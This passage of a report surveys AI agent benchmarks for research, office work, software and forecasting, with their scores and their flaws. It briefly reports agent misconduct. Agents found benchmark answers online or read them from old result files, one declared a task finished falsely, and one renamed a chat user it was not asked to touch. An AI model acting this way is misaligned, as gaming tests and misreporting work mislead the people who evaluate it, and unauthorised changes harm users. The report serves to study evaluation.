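Liu and colleagues argue that neither version of LAB-Bench properly tests expert judgment. Scientists have to weigh imperfect evidence, work within the limits of an experiment and justify what to do next, and a question with one short answer tests little of this. OpenAI's alternative, LifeSciBench, has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, who also wrote a detailed marking scheme for each task. The best model, OpenAI's own GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1 percent of the tasks, and 171 tasks were not passed by any model.

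The criticism is fair for LAB-Bench but less so for LABBench2, which includes 150 questions about why a panel of medical experts rejected a study as evidence. In its call, Open Philanthropy also wanted benchmarks to show how well an agent recovers when an experiment or analysis goes wrong. LifeSciBench does not measure this because each model submits one answer and gets no feedback.

### CORE-Bench

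Arvind Narayanan's group at Princeton began with a more basic part of research, computational reproducibility, which means running a study's own code on its own data and getting the same results. Attempts often fail because the code needs an old version of some software or the instructions leave out a step. In a 2022 challenge, volunteers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine learning papers, although all 28 came with code and data.

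Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, built 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The papers came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers share code in runnable form. Each paper provides tasks at three levels:

- Easy: the agent receives the output of a successful run and has to find the results in it.
- Medium: the agent also has to run the code, but it receives a file that sets up the right software.
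- Hard: the agent receives only the code, the data and a short instruction file, so it has to work out the setup itself.

At every level, the agent must correctly answer all questions about the results, such as the accuracy of a model or a value in a chart. Some programs give slightly different results each time, so the group ran each one three times and accepted any answer within the range it would expect from another run.

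The group spent a few days adapting the AutoGPT scaffold, adding hints about common mistakes and a check on the format of the answer. With GPT-4o, the adapted version, CORE-Agent, solved 60 percent of the easy tasks, 58 percent of the medium ones and 21 percent of the hard ones. The original AutoGPT solved only 7 percent of the hard tasks. Raising CORE-Agent's spending limit from $4 to $10 per task helped little, because agents that failed tended to get stuck repeatedly installing the same software.

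CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results the group could reproduce, and only code that runs in under 45 minutes. These choices made grading practical but also made the tasks easier than reproducing an arbitrary paper. A high score does not show that an agent can recognize a paper whose results are wrong.

The CORE-Bench paper does not credit Open Philanthropy, so its link to the 2023 call is inferred. Two later papers by the same group acknowledge the foundation's support, one under its old name and one under its new one.

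### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the first of the two acknowledged papers, addresses the difficulty of comparing scores across scaffolds and budgets, which had also affected Cybench. It describes a common system that runs agents on many benchmarks, records what they cost and saves everything they do. The system cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of computers at once. The group used it for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000.

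Higher spending often brought no benefit. In 21 of 36 comparisons, letting a model reason more left its accuracy the same or lowered it. On one web-browsing benchmark, two agents differed by two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577.

The saved records also showed problems that were not visible in the scores. Some agents found a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and others used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Many benchmarks give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details, although the difference would matter a great deal to a business. The group also had to drop one scaffold from its analysis after finding that its instructions contained examples from the test.

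### How CORE-Bench was solved

The group had tested each model on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent to compare the models on equal terms. In late 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tried Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, and got a far higher score. Sayash Kapoor of the Princeton group confirmed the result and announced it on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

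The table shows the best scores for four Claude models on the hard level before any grading corrections. The scores come from Kapoor's announcement and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.1. Kapoor was unsure why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have begun to hinder stronger models. Either explanation would undermine the idea that one scaffold tests every model fairly.

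Correcting the grading then raised the score from 78 to 95 percent. The group accepted answers to eight tasks that it had wrongly marked as failures, and removed a task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The model stayed the same throughout, and about two-thirds of the total rise from 42 to 95 percent came from the scaffold and one-third from the grading.

Few of the grading errors mattered when the best agents solved only a fifth of the tasks. Stronger agents found shortcuts, and they also found valid methods that the group had not expected and the grader rejected. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of the tasks allowed an agent to skip the intended work, for example by reading an answer from a file of old results, and that 15 tasks contained errors.

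This casts some doubt on the 95 percent score, but not on the conclusion that CORE-Bench was close to solved. The group corrected the tasks, removed the shortcuts and added new papers to make a 39-task version, on which Opus 4.5 with Claude Code still scored 90 percent. The newer Opus 4.6 scored 100 percent with CORE-Agent, the scaffold with which Opus 4.5 had scored lower. GPT-5.4 scored only 51 percent with CORE-Agent but 95 percent with Codex CLI. Agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, so their performance was not specific to the original fields.

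Nadgir and colleagues argue that a saturated benchmark can still measure other things, such as cost and reliability. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of one version of GPT-5.4 at about 60 percent lower cost. Agents also underestimated their own work. They succeeded in 93 percent of repeated runs but on average put their chance of being right at 32 percent.

The group also tested whether the agents save researchers time. Five of its members reproduced results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, using Codex CLI in half of them. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit. The agent did essentially all the work in 19 of the 25 sessions that used it. This is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark score, but the participants were members of the team and knew when they had help. They also had no independently verified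 answers to check their results against.

### RExBench

RExBench tests whether coding agents can make the changes to a method that researchers often want to try after reproducing a result. Two of its six authors, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, led the Boston University grant on the same subject, so RExBench is probably a product of that grant, although it counts as an inferred output.

According to a survey in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), RExBench contains 12 expert-written extensions of published AI papers and their code. It is clearly more demanding than CORE-Bench, where the agent only has to get existing code to run. Each extension accounts for about eight percentage points of the score, so small differences between agents mean little.

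RExBench first appeared in 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in the proceedings of its 2026 meeting. Papers on other research benchmarks cite it, including *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which tests coding agents on engineering tasks in science.

### The Stanford idea study

Tatsunori Hashimoto's project at Stanford tested whether models can come up with good research ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Hashimoto and two colleagues recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote new research ideas, and reviewers judged these alongside ideas from an AI system without knowing which were which.

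The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. They rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible. Open Philanthropy described the grant as being for a large experiment on ideas for machine learning projects. The study matches that description, but its link to the grant is inferred.

The reviewers saw only descriptions of the ideas, not results. An idea may look novel because experienced researchers can see that it won't work and so haven't tried it. Hashimoto's group acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, so it proposed a second study in which researchers would turn the ideas into full projects, to test whether the ratings predict better research. The first study alone shows that AI ideas impress reviewers, but not that they lead to better science.

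The Stanford study measured something closer to real scientific judgment than the other benchmarks did, but its results, even if convincing, would be hard to keep up to date as models rapidly improved. The Princeton group can run a new model on CORE-Bench in hours, whereas repeating the Stanford study would mean recruiting dozens of experts again. Judging the finished projects would take even longer.

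### Replication and the remaining projects

The Center for Open Science's project tests whether a model can tell that a published finding is wrong, which CORE-Bench does not test. According to Wu, models read a paper and predict whether its main findings would hold up in an independent test. Replication here means testing the same question with new data, whereas CORE-Bench reuses the original data.

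Earlier projects had tried to reproduce or replicate findings from hundreds of papers in the social and behavioral sciences, so the team could compare a model's predictions with those outcomes. It could also compare models with human experts, who had judged at least 2,400 papers, and with prediction markets, in which people bet on whether a finding will replicate. The two-year plan also included improving models' ability to carry out replications themselves.

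Open Philanthropy's announcements of the grants to the Algorithmic Research Group, Oxford and Cambridge describe only planned work. As Open Philanthropy describes it, the Oxford project is similar to CORE-Bench but uses papers from computational science and engineering, which the original CORE-Bench did not cover. Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge group two years to develop its data science benchmark.

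## Office work, software and forecasting benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

Benchmarks of office work, software engineering and forecasting received much less money than those of research and hacking, but of all the projects funded by the call, the forecasting projects show AI systems gaining on skilled people over the longest period. In mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters was far ahead of the ten best bots on the forecasting website Metaculus. By the summer of 2026, the team's lead was small enough that it could have been due to luck.

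### TheAgentCompany

Graham Neubig's group at Carnegie Mellon released TheAgentCompany in December 2024. Its subtitle, "Benchmarking LLM Agents on Consequential Real World Tasks", repeats the title of the call, and the paper credits a grant from Open Philanthropy.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm in which the agent is an employee. The agent has a browser, a code editor, a Linux terminal and access to four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for project plans and RocketChat for messages. All four are open-source programs, which the researchers filled with data from actual software projects and material they created themselves. Anyone can run the whole firm on their own computer and reset it after a task. This avoids the problem that Kang's audit found in OSWorld, where live websites had changed.

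Some of the information an agent needs is not in any file, so the agent has to ask a colleague on RocketChat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the colleagues, each of whom has a written profile. In one task, the agent fills in a tax form and has to ask the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. The group checked an early version of the 41 tasks that involve colleagues and found only one run in which a simulated colleague had misbehaved.

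To choose economically important work, the group searched the US Department of Labor's database of occupations for jobs with many workers and high pay. Leading candidates included general managers, nurses, software developers and financial managers. The group dropped nursing because it requires physical work, and chose a software company as the setting because the other jobs all exist there. Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science and 12 in finance, so few tasks cover the work of accountants, one of the three occupations that Open Philanthropy named in the grant.

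Each task has several checkpoints, which are worth points. Programs check most of them, for example by looking for a file or a message to the right person, and Claude helps judge the results in 51 tasks. The score combines the share of points earned with a bonus for finishing:

Score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

In one task, the agent manages a "sprint", a short period of planned work, for a database project. It moves the unfinished items to the next sprint (2 points out of 2) and notifies the people responsible (1 out of 1). It then downloads the code but can't run the script that measures how much of the code the tests cover (1 out of 2). It never writes the summary report (0 out of 2) or revises it after a manager's comments (0 out of 1). It earns 4 of 8 points without finishing the task, so it scores 0.5 × 4/8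 + 0 = 0.25.

An agent with 7 of the 8 points would score only 0.44, and the last point would raise that to 1. The bonus makes sense for an employer, who may have little use for an almost finished job. But it brings back some of the sudden jumps that Open Philanthropy had hoped partial credit would smooth out.

At release, the best agent completed 24 percent of the tasks. When the group added newer models in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 30.3 percent of the tasks with an average score of 39.3 percent, at about $4 per task. These agents used OpenHands, the scaffold from the company Neubig co-founded. GPT-4o completed 8.6 percent of the tasks with OpenHands but only 4.0 percent with OWL RolePlay, which divides the work among several agents that often lose track of one another's progress.

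Agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance. Many models completed none of the administrative or finance tasks, although most people would find these easier than the software tasks. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers concentrated on coding because it has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while office records are usually private. If they are right, this is some evidence for the objection that a benchmark gives developers a target.

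Many failures came from small obstacles. OpenHands reads web pages as text, and it often got stuck on a welcome message in ownCloud because it couldn't click the "x" to close it. OWL, which uses images of the page, had less trouble. Such failures reflect the scaffold more than the model's ability to do office work.

Other mistakes were stranger. One agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, received a name, and then declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another could not find the right person on RocketChat, so it renamed a different user to match.

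The group had no money to test human professionals, so nobody knows what a competent employee would score. It also cautioned that the results do not show AI could take over a whole job, because the tasks are well-defined pieces of jobs. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, so its 30 percent score is a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

*TheMCPCompany* (2025), a benchmark by other researchers that tests agents with large sets of tools, reuses the simulated firm because it resembles real workplaces more closely and offers agents many more possible actions than other benchmarks do.

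### SWE-bench Multimodal

The most likely product of the grant to Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton is *SWE-bench Multimodal*, which came out five months after the award. In the paper, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy, Oracle and the National Science Foundation. They do not say which Open Philanthropy grant they mean, but Narasimhan is one of the authors and the subject matches Open Philanthropy's description of the grant. The group released SWE-bench, its best-known benchmark, in October 2023, before the call opened.

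In the original SWE-bench, an agent receives the code of a real Python project and a report of a bug or missing feature. It has to change the code to pass tests of the repair without breaking anything that worked before. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the human-checked version of the benchmark no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

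SWE-bench Multimodal applies the same method to 619 problems from 17 JavaScript projects, such as tools for drawing maps and diagrams. Each problem includes an image, often a screenshot of the bug. The group found 1,478 suitable changes with images among 135,000 proposed code changes, but could get only 679 to run. It then removed those with unreliable tests or impossible requirements. The group estimates that 44 percent of the remaining problems would take a developer more than an hour and 6 percent more than four hours, so only the hardest clearly meet the call's rule of thumb.

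The best agents solved 12.2 percent of the problems, when the top score on a popular subset of the original SWE-bench was 43 percent. Part of the difference arose because developers had built some scaffolds specifically for Python. Yang and colleagues tried to adapt four leading open-source systems and gave up on two. A third, Agentless, solved none of the practice problems until the group spent 15 hours writing a new component for it. Its best score on the main test was then 6.2 percent. The highest scores came from SWE-agent, which lets the model decide how to look for the bug.

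The group built SWE-agent and also adapted the competing systems, so the ranking deserves some caution. There is better support for the more general finding that some of the rapid progress on SWE-bench came from fitting agents to one programming language and did not carry over to another.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting benchmarks usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. For example, Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl. Its professional forecasters gave a probability of 78 percent and the bots gave 20 percent. He did not attend, so the professionals would score 0.78² = 0.61 and the bots 0.20² = 0.04. These benchmarks average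 scores over many questions because luck plays a large part in any one.

Questions about future events also avoid the risk, present in most other benchmarks, that a model read the answers during training. But researchers must wait for the outcomes, and to compare models fairly with people, they need both to forecast at the same time.

### ForecastBench

Open Philanthropy gave its smallest forecasting grant to the Forecasting Research Institute to create a benchmark with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley. The institute released ForecastBench in 2024. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) write that an Open Philanthropy grant would fund the benchmark's maintenance until at least mid-2027. Steinhardt is not an author, but two authors were at Berkeley, so ForecastBench is very probably the planned collaboration.

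The benchmark takes "market" questions from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and bases "dataset" questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent, on published statistics. Every two weeks the institute releases 1,000 questions and gives AI developers 24 hours to submit forecasts, which is too little time for people to answer them by hand.

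In 2024 the institute also gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had a score of 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, even though it was given the crowd's forecast on market questions. The best score without the crowd's forecasts was 0.136. Models were especially poor at estimating the probability that two events would both happen.

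By October 2025, models forecast more accurately than the public but less accurately than superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a comparison of several analyses, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). The gap was only slightly smaller than in 2024, although the questions had changed.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because they often concern unusual events, while dataset questions reward looking up many past figures.

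The main weakness of this result is that the institute last polled its superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the questions that newer systems answered. This estimate becomes less reliable every year.

*The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none clearly beat it. A system could therefore do well on market questions by staying close to the price, with little judgment of its own. The critique also found that the superforecasters' published rating fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale had moved, although their underlying score had not changed. Ratings from different dates are therefore not comparable.

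### FutureSearch's benchmarks

Open Philanthropy says its grant to FutureSearch, a company that builds research and forecasting agents, was for a free benchmark on geopolitical events. FutureSearch has since released benchmarks of web research and forecasting. They count as inferred outputs of the grant, and the web-research benchmarks are further from what the grant described.

*Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024) described FutureSearch's first eight research tasks, which came from its customers in finance and consulting. In May 2025, *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) introduced 89 tasks with answers that skilled people had worked out. Because the web changes constantly, FutureSearch built RetroSearch, a frozen copy of part of the web, so that agents tested at different times would have the same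 pages available.

When an agent searches, RetroSearch runs a real web search, removes every result for which it has no saved copy, writes new summaries from the saved pages and returns the list in Google's format. Bosse and colleagues found that agents did about as well with RetroSearch as on the live web. The benchmark has since grown to 169 tasks. On FutureSearch's leaderboard of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of 0.553, ahead of the newer Opus 4.8 at 0.502.

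A frozen web also lets researchers test forecasts without waiting. In "pastcasting", the agent sees only older pages and forecasts an event whose outcome the testers already know. Karger and colleagues describe several earlier benchmarks that tested models on resolved questions. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) presented the first edition of FutureSearch's own pastcasting benchmark. With pastcasting, developers can rerun the same questions as often as they like to find out whether a change to their agent helped, which FutureSearch explains they can't do in a live tournament.

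The second edition has 1,417 questions and a collection of 15 million documents. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. The third edition has 2,386 questions, and Epoch AI's *BTF-3* tracks its results. In the summer of 2026, FutureSearch's own agent, which combines several runs, scored 0.116, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, and GPT-6 Astra on a low reasoning setting scored 0.135.

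Pastcasting again raises the risk that answers leak to the model. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, and the questions date from late April and May and resolved over the following months. FutureSearch therefore asked the model about five hard-to-guess events in May, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got none right. Opus 5's advantage was also no larger on the questions that resolved earliest. These checks make it unlikely that Opus 5 had memorized the outcomes, but FutureSearch could not rule out that knowing more recent news helped it search more effectively.

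The leaderboard ranks agents but includes no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether agents forecast as well as people. A company's first place on its own benchmark is weak evidence of skill. FutureSearch's second place among 284 bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament is stronger evidence.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus opened the first of four quarterly tournaments in July 2024, each with $30,000 in prizes for people who build forecasting bots. The tournaments match the series of contests between models and people that Open Philanthropy funded. Metaculus continued the series after those four rounds and now calls it FutureEval.

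Professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. For the bot team, Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and scores the teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

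Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists every comparison so far.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals in the first year. Each comparison used about a hundred questions or fewer, and Metaculus notes that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout that year. The change by spring 2026 was too large to be explained by the small samples. There was no comparison in the fall of 2025, so it is unclear how quickly the bots caught up.

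In spring, the professionals were more accurate on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, but by summer only four did. The remaining 0.26-point gap between the teams is tiny compared with the variation between questions, but the sample is too small to prove that the teams are equal.

Metaculus enters its own simple bots in the competition, each running one search and one prompt. Through mid-2025, those with the newest models always finished in the top six, and Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold. In spring 2026, however, none of its bots reached the top ten, which suggests that other builders' scaffolds had begun to help. Combining forecasts helps only if the bots are good. In summer, the combined forecast of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals,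 while that of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, a result that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called a "statistical dead heat". In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville had written that models could not compete with the best people. He withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though by then he was working with Preseen. A bot called laertes won the summer Cup. Each season has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

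### Where the forecasting benchmarks disagree

The best AI systems are now close to skilled human forecasters on both ForecastBench and Metaculus, but their progress relative to humans differed between the two. On ForecastBench, models had overtaken the public by October 2025 and were approaching the superforecasters. In Metaculus's tournaments, the professionals had their largest lead in the second quarter of that year. The systems also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Cassi's system led ForecastBench in July 2026 but had finished sixth in Metaculus's spring tournament, and FutureSearch's best bot was only nineteenth on ForecastBench.

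The choice of questions probably explains part of this. ForecastBench draws many of its questions from statistical series, which suit a system that can quickly look up past figures. Metaculus's results fit this explanation. In spring 2026, the bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although that breakdown included only 21 numerical questions.

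Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters who answer the same questions in the same season, while ForecastBench extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Metaculus is therefore the fairer test of whether AI has caught up with human forecasters, but ForecastBench has many more questions, which makes it better for comparing AI systems with each other.

Both benchmarks include some questions that would not matter to a government or a business. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and Metaculus includes questions about podcast rankings. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to poll superforecasters again in the fall of 2026, which would at least replace the two-year-old human forecasts.
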